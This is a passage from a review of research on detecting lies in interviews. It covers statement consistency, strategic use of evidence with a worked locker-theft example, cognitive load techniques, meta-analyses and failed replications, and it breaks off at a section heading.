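One of Hudson and colleagues' results seems to contradict this reading. They report that ratings of overall consistency predicted which statements were true, even though none of the component ratings did. This result probably comes from a problem with the statistical model, which gave each pair of statements its own baseline. A pair's truth is the same for every reader, so the baselines alone can account for which pairs were true. The confidence interval for overall consistency runs from 0.11 to 0.12, while those for the other ratings run from nearly −4 to nearly 4, which suggests that the model did not fit properly. Readers' verdicts also closely followed their impressions of consistency,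 so the verdicts should have beaten chance if those impressions had tracked the truth.

Hudson and colleagues also tested whether people know which cues they rely on. Before reading anything, participants rated how strongly each cue indicates honesty or lying. These ratings barely predicted which cues their verdicts followed, with no correlation larger than 0.17 in either direction. But each participant gave only four verdicts, too few to show reliably what that person relied on, so the correlations would have been low even if people understood their own reasoning quite well.

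### Changing the consistency and watching the verdict

In Hudson and colleagues' study, readers gave each verdict before they rated how consistent the statements were. Readers who had just called a speaker a liar might have rated the statements as less consistent to match their verdict. To find out whether inconsistency itself affects people's verdicts, researchers have to vary it while keeping the rest of the case the same.

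Berman (1995), in *Effects of Inconsistencies in Eyewitness Testimony on Mock-Juror Decisionmaking*, showed 100 community members and 200 students one of four versions of a filmed trial that depended mainly on one eyewitness. The witness was consistent, added information missing from the pretrial investigation, contradicted a pretrial statement, or made contradictory statements on the stand. Mock jurors in experiments of this kind typically find an inconsistent witness less credible, so lawyers have good reason to point out inconsistencies, whether or not the witness is wrong about anything important.

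Observers react differently to different kinds of inconsistency. In the thesis *Come lie with me*, Sakrisvold (2022) gave readers short written cases and varied how well different people's accounts matched. Readers found accounts that contradicted each other less believable and thought guilt more likely, but they believed accounts that merely had few details in common as much as consistent ones.

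This is better judgement than the consistency heuristic would produce, because two honest people often notice different parts of the same event. However, the readers may never have noticed the low overlap, and their verdicts would be the same as if they had noticed it and rightly ignored it. Sakrisvold suggests that people are inattentive to overlap, in which case they would also miss it when it mattered.

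### More statements and better beliefs

Strömwall, Granhag and Jonsson (2003), in *Deception among pairs*, tested whether observers judge more accurately when they have more statements to compare. An interviewer questioned 10 lying and 10 truthful pairs of suspects about an alibi, each suspect twice, and 120 students judged the interviews. Students with access to many of the statements were no more accurate than students with access to fewer, and accuracy was modest overall. The reason students gave most often for their verdicts was whether the two partners agreed.

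That rule was a poor one for this kind of suspect. In the same three researchers' other experiment on lying and truthful pairs, the lying partners agreed with each other more than the truthful ones did. If the same was true here, extra statements gave the students more chances to be impressed by a rehearsed story. More material helps only if liars and truth tellers differ in it and observers interpret that difference correctly.

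Observers might also do better if they knew which cues to trust. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, asked 246 people whether each of 17 verbal cues is more common in lies, more common in truths or equally common in both. The participants then judged four true and four false accounts of bad experiences, as video, audio or a transcript. Their answers about the cues matched earlier research on an average of only 5.5 of the 17. Inconsistency was the cue they agreed about most, and 76% said liars show more of it.

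People with more accurate beliefs rated the true accounts as slightly more credible (r = 0.14), but the accuracy of their beliefs was unrelated to how they rated the false ones (r = 0.01). Their yes-or-no verdicts were not significantly more accurate for either. Overall, participants were right about 59% of the true accounts and 38% of the false ones, whether they watched, listened or read.

A correlation of 0.14 accounts for about 2% of the variation in the ratings, so better beliefs would help very little even if they caused the whole effect. The scoring may also partly explain the weak correlation. Bogaard and colleagues counted "liars are more inconsistent" as a correct belief, although the pooled estimates are small for contradictions within one interview and close to zero for differences between interviews. A participant who had read that research and answered "no difference" would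 have lost a point. Each account also came from a single short interview, so participants had no earlier statement or independent evidence to compare it with.

### Exposing, noticing and weighing

An inconsistency can help a judge only if the questioning exposes it and the judge notices it and gives it the right weight. Any one of these steps can fail on its own, and the judge's verdict alone doesn't show which one did.

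*Exposing* an inconsistency means getting it into the record. This fails when the questions let liars repeat what they rehearsed. In Hudson and colleagues' experiment, asking one open question twice produced no clear difference between liars and truth tellers, so even a perfect reader would have gained little.

People can fail to *notice* an inconsistency even when it is on the page. *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* reports an experiment in which many people missed contradictory statements in brief paragraphs. When they later had to recall the text, these readers often remembered only one of the two statements, or neither, or explained the conflict away. The paper's explanation is that they held too firmly to their overall interpretation of the text, or to what they already believed. These readers were not trying to catch a liar, and a suspicious judge might read more carefully.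 But an interview can last for hours, with the contradictory statements far apart, and a judge who has already accepted the story has the same reason to explain away a conflict.

*Weighing* an inconsistency correctly means changing one's mind by as much as its diagnostic value justifies. A judge can wrongly treat a detail the suspect left out of the second interview as a sign of lying. A judge can also give an inconsistency too little weight, for example by accepting a poor excuse for a conflict between a story and a door log because the suspect has told the story the same way every time. Telling observers which cue to look for can improve noticing and weighing, but it can't help if the interview exposed no inconsistency.

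Suppose again that half of the people questioned are lying, and that 10% of the liars and 2% of the truth tellers contradict themselves. A judge who disbelieves only the people who contradict themselves is right 54% of the time. If better questions lead 40% of the liars to contradict themselves, but still only 2% of the truth tellers, the same judge is right 69% of the time.

If the judge misses half of the contradictions, accuracy falls from 69% to about 60%. If the judge catches them all but also disbelieves anyone who drops a detail between interviews, accuracy falls to about 58%, assuming that 60% of liars and 60% of truth tellers drop a detail, whether or not they contradict themselves. The judge then loses most of the benefit of the better questions by counting honest omissions as lies.

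## Strategic use of evidence: letting a suspect contradict what the questioner already knows

Statement-evidence inconsistency is the only kind that separates liars from truth tellers by a wide margin (g = 1.38 in the pooled research). How often it appears depends on how the interviewer handles the evidence. A suspect who learns at the start that a camera filmed him at the scene can invent a harmless reason for being there. If the interviewer first asks where he was, he may say he was at home, contradicting the footage.

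*Strategic use of evidence* (SUE) is an interview method that takes advantage of this. The interviewer asks about what the evidence covers before revealing it. Maria Hartwig, Pär Anders Granhag and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg developed the method in the early 2000s, and Hartwig's thesis, *Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (2005), describes the first experiments.

Police often present their evidence first. Hartwig cites a study by Leo (1996) of 182 American interrogations in which the interrogator typically did this, and some interrogation manuals recommend it. Hartwig also tested how well detectives spot lies when they can question a suspect however they like. Thirty Swedish officers, averaging 22 years in the police, each interviewed one mock suspect and watched a colleague's interview with another. They were right 56.7% of the time in both roles, so choosing their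 own questions did not help them.

### What the suspect thinks the interviewer knows

The theory behind SUE is that suspects estimate what the interviewer already knows, choose a counter-interrogation strategy to suit that estimate, and answer accordingly. According to *Interviewing Suspects in Denial* (May, Granhag and Tekin, 2017), guilty suspects see no point in hiding something they think the police already know. They usually withhold what they think the police don't know. An interviewer who says nothing about the evidence encourages suspects to underestimate it.

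When an interviewer asks for a free account, guilty suspects can leave out the incriminating part, which is called avoidance. A direct question about it makes avoidance harder, so they tend to deny the fact instead.

Innocent suspects usually volunteer what they know. Pérez-Campos Mayoral, Severino and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Interrogation*, attribute this partly to a belief that people get what they deserve, and partly to an illusion of transparency, in which people overestimate how well others can see their thoughts and feelings. Hartwig's mock suspects fitted this description. About 61% of the liars had a strategy before the interview, compared with 38% of the truth tellers. Afterwards, 83% of the truth tellers thought the interviewer would believe them, compared with 51% of the liars. Many of these truth tellers expected to be believed because they felt that their innocence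 showed.

The theory therefore predicts that guilty and innocent suspects will react in opposite ways to questions about the same fact, provided an innocent person could admit that fact without embarrassment. An innocent man who went to the station to meet a lover might omit or deny the visit, just as a guilty man would.

### One case from the first question to the last

Suppose the police want to find the person who collected a package of stolen bank cards from a locker at the central station on 24 August. A camera filmed a man taking a package from one of the lockers at 7.30 that evening. The film doesn't show what was in the package, and many people collect ordinary parcels there. The man was either collecting the cards, in which case he is guilty, or innocently picking up shoes he had ordered online.

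| What the interviewer does | Guilty suspect's likely answer | Innocent suspect's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for everything he did that evening | He left work at six, bought some food and went home | He left work at six, picked up some shoes at the station and went home |
| Asks about his route and any stops | He walked straight home from the supermarket | He stopped at the station |
| Asks whether he was at the station at any time that week | No | Yes, on the 24th |
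| Asks whether he uses the lockers there, or ever collects things for other people | No to both | He used a locker for the shoes, but doesn't collect things for others |
| Mentions information that he visited the station recently | He may have walked through it on his way home | Yes, as he said |
| Mentions camera footage of him at the station on 24 August | He now remembers going in for a coffee | Yes, as he said |
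| Mentions footage of him taking a package from a locker at 7.30 p.m. | A friend asked him to collect it, and he doesn't know what was in it | It was the shoes, and he can show the order |

The free account comes first to give the innocent man a chance to mention the station unprompted. If he doesn't, that means little, since he may have thought the errand too trivial to include.

The narrowing questions, which Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues call a funnel, make the suspect give a definite answer about something he had left out. They also close off innocent explanations before he knows he will need one. By the end of the interview, the guilty man wants to say that he collected the package for a friend, but he has already denied collecting things for other people. If the interviewer had skipped that question, the man's last answer would have contradicted less of what he had said earlier.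 The interviewer also has to ask about other places and activities, because asking only about the station would reveal that the police know something about it.

The interviewer then discloses the evidence in steps. The *Evidence Framing Matrix* is a plan for doing this with a single piece of evidence. The interviewer begins by describing it as coming from a weak source ("information") and in vague terms ("the station recently"), and ends with a strong source ("camera footage") and precise terms ("a locker at 7.30 p.m. on 24 August"). Granhag, Stromwall and colleagues (2013), in *Eliciting Cues to Deception by Tactical Disclosure of Evidence*, first tested this against early disclosure and a simpler form of late disclosure. According to Vrij and colleagues, stepwise disclosure worked best for drawing out differences between liars and truth tellers.

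At each step, the guilty man is tempted to admit only as much as he has to. His first account contradicted the film, which is a statement-evidence inconsistency. When he changes it to fit what he has just heard, he also contradicts what he said a few minutes earlier, which is a within-statement inconsistency. He can avoid this by sticking to his denial, but then he still contradicts the film.

If the interviewer had started by describing the film, the guilty man could have said he was collecting shoes. The police could still have asked him for proof of the order, but his account would have sounded the same as the innocent man's.

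An honest suspect can also change his story. If the police question the innocent man two months later, he may have forgotten the errand. He may then deny that he was at the station, and remember the errand only when the interviewer mentions the film. Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues acknowledge that normal memory produces inconsistencies, and advise interviewers to ask for an explanation without accusing the suspect. This advice matters more in real cases than in most experiments, where honest suspects have had little time to forget.

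### Does the method improve judgements?

Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2005), in *Detecting Deception Via Strategic Disclosure of Evidence*, began by testing only when the evidence was revealed. Guilty suspects stole money from a briefcase in a shop, while innocent suspects visited the same shop for a task that involved touching the briefcase. The evidence, true of both groups, was that witnesses had seen the suspect in the shop and that the suspect's fingerprints were on the briefcase. An interviewer asked each of the 58 suspects for a free account and then asked specific questions, revealing the evidence at either the start or the end of the interview.

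When suspects heard the evidence at the start, liars and truth tellers rarely contradicted it. When the interviewer held it back, liars mentioned the incriminating facts less often than truth tellers did, and contradicted the evidence more when asked directly. Of the 116 students who watched the interviews on video, those who saw late disclosure correctly judged whether the suspect was lying 61.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for those who saw early disclosure.

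The gap of 19 percentage points makes the method look better than it was. Students gave 37 correct verdicts out of 60 after late disclosure and 24 out of 56 after early disclosure. Guessing alone would produce 37 or more correct verdicts out of 60 about one time in twenty, so the late-disclosure group was not far above chance. Much of the gap came from the early-disclosure group doing worse than chance. The students who saw late disclosure caught 68% of the lies but believed only 54% of the true accounts.

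The most impressive result comes from an experiment in which the judges asked the questions. Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, had 82 police trainees each interview one mock suspect. Half of the trainees first took about three hours of training. They learned to pick out the incriminating facts in a case file, ask about them without revealing them, and disclose the evidence at the end, and they practised on one another. Of the trained interviewers, 85.4% correctly judged whether their suspect was lying, compared with 56.1% of the untrained ones.

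Going by the percentages in Hartwig's thesis, the trained interviewers caught 18 of 21 liars and believed 17 of 20 truth tellers, while the untrained ones caught 11 of 20 liars and believed 12 of 21 truth tellers. Liars contradicted the evidence more when a trained interviewer questioned them, but truth tellers did not. Only the trained interviewers' verdicts followed how inconsistent the suspects were. The training seems to have helped interviewers both to draw out liars' inconsistencies and to use them in judging who was lying.

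Most interviewers should probably expect accuracy below 85%. A judge using a single normally distributed cue would need an effect size of about 2.1 to reach that level, but the pooled estimate is 1.38, which allows only 75%. The trained group was also small, so the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 72% to 93%.

Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues report a lower figure from an American experiment by Luke and colleagues (2016), in which 59 law enforcement officers each interviewed one mock suspect. Trained officers were right 65% of the time and untrained officers 43%. Luke and colleagues suggest that experienced officers may already have their own approach to interviewing, which would make them harder to train than recruits. But an unusually high first result often shrinks when researchers repeat the experiment, even if the new trainees are equally teachable.

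Sandham (2020), in *Improving professional observers veracity judgments*, asked police officers to judge suspects after three kinds of interview. The officers were right 48% of the time after control interviews and 51% after SUE interviews, in which the interviewer saved all the evidence for the end. They were right 68% of the time after "tactical" interviews, in which the interviewer revealed the evidence piece by piece, and were about equally accurate for liars and truth tellers. This supports gradual disclosure, but it also shows that an observer may gain nothing from watching an interviewer withhold evidence.

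### Practising on simulated suspects

The most recent trial helps distinguish exposing an inconsistency from using it. In *Using large language model based AI suspects to train strategic use*, Li, Granhag and colleagues (2026) divided 78 members of the public in China into three groups. The control group received no training, and a second group received written and video instruction in SUE and the framing matrix. The third group received the same instruction, then practised on two suspects simulated by GPT-3.5, with feedback from the experimenter after each interview. Each participant then had up to ten minutes to interview a human volunteer playing someone whose backpack containing explosives had been found at a train station. The interviewer had three pieces of evidence.

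| Training | Average inconsistencies with the evidence: liars | Average inconsistencies with the evidence: truth tellers | Liars caught | Truth tellers believed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 | 0.38 | 9 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 46.2% |
| Instruction | 4.46 | 0.77 | 10 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 61.5% |
| Instruction and practice | 4.46 | 0.15 | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 88.5% |

Instructing interviewers, even without practice, made liars contradict the evidence about three times as often. It also seems to have produced some inconsistencies within the liars' own statements. Liars averaged 0.23 of these with untrained interviewers, 0.85 with instructed interviewers and 1.31 with interviewers who had also practised, while truth tellers averaged 0.15 in every group. The difference between liars and truth tellers was statistically significant only in the practice group.

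But the instructed interviewers were not significantly more accurate than the untrained ones. They caught about as many liars as the other groups and disbelieved 7 of the 13 truth tellers. These truth tellers averaged 0.77 inconsistencies with a standard deviation of 2.49, which implies that one had nine, another had one, and the other 11 had none. The interviewers must therefore have disbelieved at least five people whose accounts never contradicted the evidence. Their questioning had made inconsistency a useful cue to lying, but they did not treat the absence of inconsistency in these accounts as a sign of honesty.

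The untrained interviewers were even more suspicious, and believed only 3 of the 13 truth tellers. People usually show the opposite tendency, a truth bias, when they judge strangers. The interviewers may have been suspicious because they held evidence that linked every suspect to a bomb. In such a case, SUE may do more to clear innocent suspects than to catch guilty ones, since liars rarely volunteer incriminating facts before hearing the evidence.

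The interviewers who practised believed every truth teller, even though both simulated suspects in training had been liars. Having seen two people evade and deny, they may have found it easier to recognise someone who did neither. But Li and colleagues could not confirm how the training worked, because neither the use of framing nor the interviewers' reported reliance on inconsistencies statistically accounted for the improvement in accuracy. The advantage of practice over instruction alone fell just short of significance (p = .055), and Li and colleagues describe it as not particularly robust.

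The inconsistency counts also require caution. Liars averaged more than four inconsistencies with only three pieces of evidence, so the coders must have counted repeated denials of the same fact separately. Interviewers also used the framing matrix less with forthcoming suspects, who had already admitted what the evidence showed. Liars therefore had more chances to contradict the evidence, and the difference in counts partly reflects how often interviewers challenged them.

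### The meta-analyses

Vrij and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of eight SUE experiments that found an effect of d = 1.06 for statement-evidence consistency. A judge who made perfect use of a cue of that size would be right about 70% of the time. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (Oleszkiewicz and Watson, 2021) updated that analysis and also examined gradual disclosure, in which the interviewer reveals the evidence in stages. Guilty suspects were more inconsistent with the evidence than innocent ones, and both late and gradual disclosure drew more inconsistencies from guilty suspects than early disclosure did.

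Oleszkiewicz and Watson also found signs of small-study effects, meaning that smaller experiments tended to report larger differences, as they would if weak results had gone unpublished. They therefore advise considerable caution about the size of some effects. The direction of the main result is easier to trust, because suspects can't deliberately fit a story to evidence they don't know about.

Most of the research also comes from the people who developed the method. Hartwig or Granhag co-wrote the first tests of disclosure timing and framing, and the training experiments with Swedish police trainees, American officers and Chinese volunteers. Both co-wrote *Scientific Interrogation*, which describes SUE as easy to learn and more effective than conventional lie detection. Its abstract includes the 85.4% from the police trainees but not the 65% from the American officers, which appears later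 in the text. Vrij and colleagues, who include Granhag, acknowledge that a few laboratories have done most of the work and that independent replications would inspire more confidence.

### How suspects adapt once caught out

Disclosing one piece of evidence changes what the suspect expects from the next question. May and colleagues studied this with 88 people who each carried out a mock crime in three stages. The participants collected a locker code from an accomplice, used it to take a bag from a library locker, and then gathered and hid materials for an attack. The interviewer had evidence about the first two stages but none about the third.

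Some suspects heard all the evidence at the start. With the others, the interviewer asked about the first stage, disclosed the evidence on it, and then did the same for the second stage. In the confrontational version of this procedure, the interviewer told suspects who contradicted the evidence that they were withholding information, and moved on without letting them reply. In the non-judgemental version, the interviewer presented the evidence neutrally and paused for a response. Every interview ended with questions about the third stage.

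Suspects contradicted or left out an average of 2.4 of the six pieces of evidence in the confrontational version, 2.3 in the non-judgemental version and 1.1 when they had heard the evidence first. In both versions that held evidence back, inconsistencies fell between the first stage and the second, from an average of 1.37 to 1.00 with confrontation and from 1.48 to 0.86 without it. By the second stage, 23 of these 59 guilty suspects gave answers fully consistent with the evidence.

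May and colleagues suggest that these suspects had realised that the interviewer knew more than they first thought, and had become more open. The stages always came in the same order and involved different evidence, so part of the fall may have had other causes. Suspects who knew all the evidence from the start also showed a small, non-significant fall. But if suspects do learn this way, the interviewer's first undisclosed fact is the most useful for detecting a lie, and consistency later in the interview is weaker evidence of honesty.

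Interviewers can also use the suspect's new caution to get information. A suspect caught in one contradiction may assume the interviewer also knows about the third stage, and admit parts of it to avoid another. Suspects revealed an average of 5.6 out of 11 facts about that stage in the non-judgemental version, 4.2 in the confrontational version and 3.8 after early disclosure. Only the difference between 5.6 and 3.8 was statistically significant.

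May and colleagues argue that suspects reveal more when they remain willing to discuss the evidence. This is less clear from two earlier experiments by Tekin and colleagues. In both, confrontation produced more new information than early disclosure, but asking suspects to explain their inconsistencies did not. The interviewer's tone may explain why letting suspects respond worked in one experiment and not in another. Chance is also a plausible explanation, since May's experiment had about 30 people in each group.

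The *shift-of-strategy approach* develops this use of evidence into a separate technique. As Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues describe it, the interviewer divides the events into the periods before, during and after the crime, leaves the critical period until last, and points out whenever the suspect's account of a period contradicts the evidence. This is meant to convince the suspect that the interviewer already knows nearly everything, so that the suspect stops withholding and tries to stay credible by cooperating.

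This aim conflicts with lie detection. An interviewer who wants to expose a lie needs the suspect to keep underestimating the evidence, whereas the shift-of-strategy approach works by making the suspect overestimate it. If the approach succeeds, the suspect produces fewer inconsistencies as the interview goes on. Experiments like May's, which measure only how much guilty suspects reveal, can't show whether the approach helps distinguish guilty suspects from innocent ones.

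### What the method requires

SUE works only when the interviewer has independent evidence. According to Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues, this evidence should suggest wrongdoing without proving it, because an interviewer with conclusive proof doesn't need the method to show that a denial is false. The evidence must also be precise enough to reveal in steps. If the police have only a rumour that the man was somewhere near the station, they have nothing more specific to disclose after mentioning it.

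The technique also depends on the suspect not knowing or guessing what the evidence is. In Hartwig's interviews, disclosing the evidence early removed the difference between liars and truth tellers. A careful thief who assumes that every station has cameras can admit that he was there, give an innocent reason and remain consistent with the film. A judge who held back evidence from AI debaters would face the same problem if the debaters could guess it.

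The law can limit what interviewers withhold. Van Beek, Bull and Chen (2021) note in *When the Evidence Is Incorrect* that many countries require the police to explain early on why they suspect someone, though rarely to disclose all the evidence. No interview technique can work on a suspect who says nothing, so Li and colleagues did not allow their volunteers to stay silent or answer "no comment".

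### When the evidence is wrong

Most SUE experiments use evidence that the researchers know is correct, but police can't be sure theirs is. Van Beek and colleagues cite a British registry of 398 wrongful convictions between 1970 and 2016, of which 155 involved incorrect witness testimony and 75 involved false or misleading forensic evidence.

Incorrect evidence can make an honest answer look like a lie. If a witness mistakenly says an innocent woman was at the station, her truthful denial will contradict the evidence. When the interviewer reveals the witness's statement, she will probably stand by her account, as a stubborn liar would.

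Even a modest rate of error in the evidence can make a contradiction much less informative. Suppose 60% of liars and 10% of truth tellers contradict correct evidence. A contradiction then has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the probability of a lie from 50% to 86%. Now suppose the evidence is wrong in one case in five, and 90% of both groups contradict it when it is wrong. Then 66% of liars and 26% of truth tellers will contradict the evidence, so the ratio falls to about 2.5 and the probability of a lie rises only to 72%.

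Innocent suspects may face incorrect evidence more often than guilty ones, since a mistake may be the only reason the police suspect them. If the evidence is wrong for 30% of innocent suspects and 10% of guilty ones, a contradiction raises the probability of a lie only to 65%.

A good interviewer should therefore treat a contradiction as a possible sign that the evidence is wrong. Van Beek and colleagues tested whether experienced interviewers do this. Fifty Dutch police interviewers each questioned a student about a teacher's missing phone, using a plan that revealed the evidence gradually. The evidence included a schoolmate's claim that the student had asked him about selling a similar phone. The interviewers didn't know that the schoolmate had made this up. Every student, guilty or innocent, denied the conversation, explained that they had once quarrelled with the schoolmate, and gave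 an alibi that the police could check.

Only 11 interviewers acknowledged this, for example by saying they would investigate it. Four favoured the schoolmate's account, and the other 35 stayed neutral, often by moving on to the next topic. One of the neutral interviewers later wrote that the denial was very clearly a sign of lying.

The neutral interviewers may still have been open-minded. They had been told to follow the plan, although they could ask follow-up questions, and 11 of them made open-minded comments in a questionnaire afterwards. More experienced interviewers were less likely to respond to the new information. Van Beek and colleagues think this may be because these interviewers had trained longer ago, when courses put less emphasis on exploring a suspect's alternative explanations.

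Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues reject the deliberate use of false evidence, but that does not prevent honest mistakes. Their advice to let suspects explain any inconsistency is more useful against such mistakes. It also counts against the confrontational version of SUE, which gives an innocent person no chance to correct the record. But an explanation helps only if the interviewer follows it up. The students in van Beek's experiment had the chance to explain and offered an alibi that the police could check, but 39 of the 50 interviewers gave no sign that they would check it.

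## Does making the interview harder expose liars?

An interviewer with no independent evidence cannot use SUE and has only the suspect's answers to go on. In ordinary interviews, liars' answers are about as consistent as truth tellers'. *Imposed cognitive load* is an attempt to create a difference by making the interview mentally harder, in the hope that liars suffer more than truth tellers. Vrij, Granhag and Porter (2010), in *Pitfalls and Opportunities in Nonverbal and Verbal Lie Detection*, recommended it alongside SUE. The argument for it has four steps:

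1. Lying usually takes more mental effort than telling the truth.
2. An interviewer can use up some of a person's spare mental capacity by making the interview more demanding.
3. Liars have less capacity to spare, so their answers deteriorate more than truth tellers' answers do.
4. Observers can see the difference, and judge more accurately because of it.

There is good evidence that lying takes more effort than telling the truth, at least for short answers. Liars have to hold back the truth, keep the false version in mind and watch whether the listener believes it. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying* (Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, 2018) cites a meta-analysis of 114 studies with 3,307 participants (Suchotzki and colleagues, 2017), which found that people took longer to lie than to tell the truth. The difference was about one standard deviation, even after a correction for publication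 bias. But people deliver planned lies faster than unplanned ones, so a suspect with a rehearsed alibi may have more mental capacity to spare than the argument assumes.

It is less obvious that load will hurt liars more than truth tellers. Vrij, Granhag and Porter acknowledge that truth tellers may also have to think hard, because remembering an evening takes effort. Load is useful only if it makes the two groups easier to tell apart, and it could do the opposite if it makes everyone less consistent. Suppose liars average 5 on an inconsistency score and truth tellers 4, with a standard deviation of 2, so the effect size is 0.5. If a demanding interview adds 2 points to both averages and raises the standard deviation to 3, the effect size falls to 0.33 and the best possible accuracy falls from 60% to 57%. An observer who still disbelieves everyone above 4.5, the best cut-off for ordinary interviews,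 will now disbelieve about 69% of the truth tellers, up from 40%.

### Reverse order, second tasks and time pressure

The best-known technique is to ask for the story backwards. The office worker who claims she was at dinner would describe arriving home, then leaving the restaurant, then paying the bill. If she invented the evening and rehearsed it only forwards, she may put events in an order that contradicts her earlier account, which would be a within-statement inconsistency.

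The first experiments looked mainly for signs of lying other than inconsistency. In *Increasing cognitive load to facilitate lie detection*, Vrij, Mann and colleagues (2008) interviewed 80 mock suspects about a staged event and asked some of them to tell their stories in reverse order. In that group, liars spoke more slowly than truth tellers and mentioned fewer sounds, which may suggest that they were struggling. These differences did not appear when people told their stories in normal order.

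Another technique is to give the suspect a second task, such as remembering a car registration number while talking. In an experiment described by SciTechDaily, 164 people rated their support for various topics in the news. The researchers then told them to lie or tell the truth about the three they felt most strongly about. The lies sounded less plausible than the truths, particularly when people had a second task and believed it was important. The belief matters because a liar can otherwise neglect the second task and concentrate on lying. This technique, too, mainly affects how convincing an answer sounds.

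Time pressure is more clearly connected to inconsistency, because it gives a liar less time to check a new answer against earlier ones. Masip's interviewer pressed suspects for quick answers, and their consistency helped to identify who was guilty, but the surprise second interview may also have contributed.

Hudson and colleagues tested directly whether reverse order makes liars inconsistent. In their experiment with the stolen USB stick, about half of the 160 participants gave their second account of the documentary in reverse. They left out an average of 99 details they had given in their first account, compared with 63 for those who kept to the normal order, and they repeated fewer details (45 against 61). Among liars, omissions rose from 58 to 97, but the overall averages imply a similar rise among truth tellers, and Hudson and colleagues found no reliable sign that the effect depended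 on lying.

Reverse order can also make later accounts look more consistent. A week after a reverse-order interview, students in Dianiska and Meissner's study left out an average of 4.8 details, compared with 20.2 after the structured interview. The structured interview had drawn out more details to begin with. The difference was also about the same for true and false accounts.

### What load does to response times

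Verschuere and colleagues combined 21 experiments, with 792 participants in total, to test whether load widens the gap in response time between lies and truths. People gave true and false responses in computer tasks, with and without a source of load such as a second task, lack of sleep or a foreign language. Load significantly widened the gap in two experiments, significantly narrowed it in eight, and had no significant effect in the other 11. On average, it narrowed the gap slightly (g = −0.18).

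The gap in response times between lies and truthful answers seems to have narrowed under load because truthful answers slowed, from an average of 1,019 to 1,054 milliseconds, while lies stayed almost the same, at 1,205 and 1,201. Verschuere and colleagues think load may interfere with retrieving the truthful answer. The gap narrowed most in the three experiments that used a foreign language (g = −0.56), which is a reason for caution when judging honest people who are not speaking their first language. Only one experiment used time pressure, and its result was too imprecise to show an effect in either direction.

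Eleven of the 21 experiments Verschuere and colleagues collected were unpublished at the time, and the narrowing came mostly from these (g = −0.34, against −0.02 for the published ones). Anyone who read only the published experiments would have concluded that load made no difference on average and missed the evidence that it can make lies harder to detect.

More recent trials have not strengthened the case for the hypothesis. Brennan and Hutchison (2025), in *Reaction Time as an Actual and a Perceived Cue to Deception*, asked students to remember a pattern of either four dots in a line or six scattered dots while answering personal questions truthfully or falsely. The table compares their results with the earlier meta-analysis.

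| Source | Extra time to lie, low or no load | Extra time to lie, high load |
|---|---|---|
| Verschuere and colleagues, 21 experiments | 186 ms | 147 ms |
| Brennan and Hutchison, first experiment (75 people) | 181 ms | 353 ms |
| Brennan and Hutchison, second experiment (155 people) | 455 ms | 436 ms |

In the first experiment, the gap between lies and truthful answers was wider under high load, which is consistent with the load argument, but mostly because truthful answers were 144 milliseconds faster. The argument gives no reason to expect that, and lies were only 28 milliseconds slower. In the second experiment, which was larger and better controlled, load made no significant difference.

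Brennan and Hutchison also had three assistants judge recordings of the answers. In the second experiment, the assistants were more accurate about people who were slow to lie and less accurate about people who were slow to tell the truth, apparently because they took hesitation as a sign of lying. Anything that makes honest people hesitate could lead observers to disbelieve them. In a later experiment, reported in *The Role of Attentional Control in Deception While Under Cognitive Load* (2026), the same two researchers had one participant answer questions while another judged the answers. Cognitive load was unrelated to response times or to how well people detected lies.

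These experiments use short answers, often to unrelated questions, so the liars have no story to keep straight. Load could still make suspects contradict themselves over a long alibi, even if it doesn't slow individual lies. But the argument for load is about mental capacity in general, and the extra effort of lying shows most clearly in response times. If load used up more of liars' capacity than truth tellers', we would expect it to slow liars' answers more.

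### The failed replication of reverse order

*Does telling a story in reverse elicit cues to deceit* (Brimbal, Jones and Quinby, 2025; first published online in 2023) tested reverse order more directly, by repeating and extending two experiments that Vrij and others had published in 2012. Each participant completed a mission and then gave two interviews about it, lying in one and telling the truth in the other. In both interviews they told the story forwards and then backwards.

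Truth tellers were more detailed and more plausible than liars, but telling the story in reverse order did not increase these differences or those in the other cues that Brimbal and colleagues coded. In the second experiment, observers read transcripts or watched videos of the interviews. The order of the story affected their yes-or-no judgements of truth tellers but had no reliable effect on overall accuracy. Brimbal and colleagues recommended more work on the theory before anyone trains practitioners in the technique.

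Vrij and Leal (2023) replied that they agreed about its usefulness for imposing load. They described the accuracy of load techniques as quite low and the effects in the 2012 experiments as rather weak. They also advised against giving interviewees a second task or telling them to maintain eye contact, partly because these would not be feasible in real interviews. They still believe in the principle but say they have struggled to turn it into a valuable technique.

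They did suggest reasons for the different results. Brimbal's participants were less motivated, and truth tellers who make less effort say less and sound more like liars. The observers took part online and may not have paid attention. Inattention could explain the observers' poor judgements, but not the coders' failure to find larger differences in the interviews. Low motivation is a more likely explanation, although these truth tellers still gave more detailed and plausible accounts than the liars. If this explanation is correct, the technique would also put honest suspects at risk of being mistaken for liars whenever they were tired, resentful or reluctant to talk.

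Vrij and Leal now use reverse order mainly as a memory aid. Retelling an event backwards may remind truth tellers of new details, whereas liars prefer to keep their stories simple. Vrij and Leal cite three experiments in which truth tellers added more than liars after this instruction. Hudson and colleagues found no such benefit from reverse order itself. In their study, truth tellers added an average of 44 new details when they told the story backwards and 48 when they told it forwards.

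Vrij's group has recently tested another way to get people to say more. In *The Segmented Interview*, Deeb, Vrij and colleagues (2025) divided each suspect's first account into topics and then into smaller segments, and asked open questions about every segment. In an experiment with 80 people, this produced more information and more cues to lying than a standard structured interview. The cues they examined included complications, such as receiving the wrong pizza, which truth tellers tend to mention more often than liars. This method relies on how rich an account is and doesn't require the liar to become inconsistent.

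Independent replications like Brimbal's are unusual in this field. The journal *Legal and Criminological Psychology* published her paper, as well as the main meta-analysis of the cognitive approach and the main critique of it. *Editorial to special issue on direct replications in legal and criminological psychology* reports that a May 2024 search found only one other article in the journal, outside the special issue, with "replication" in its title.

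### Why a failed experiment settles so little

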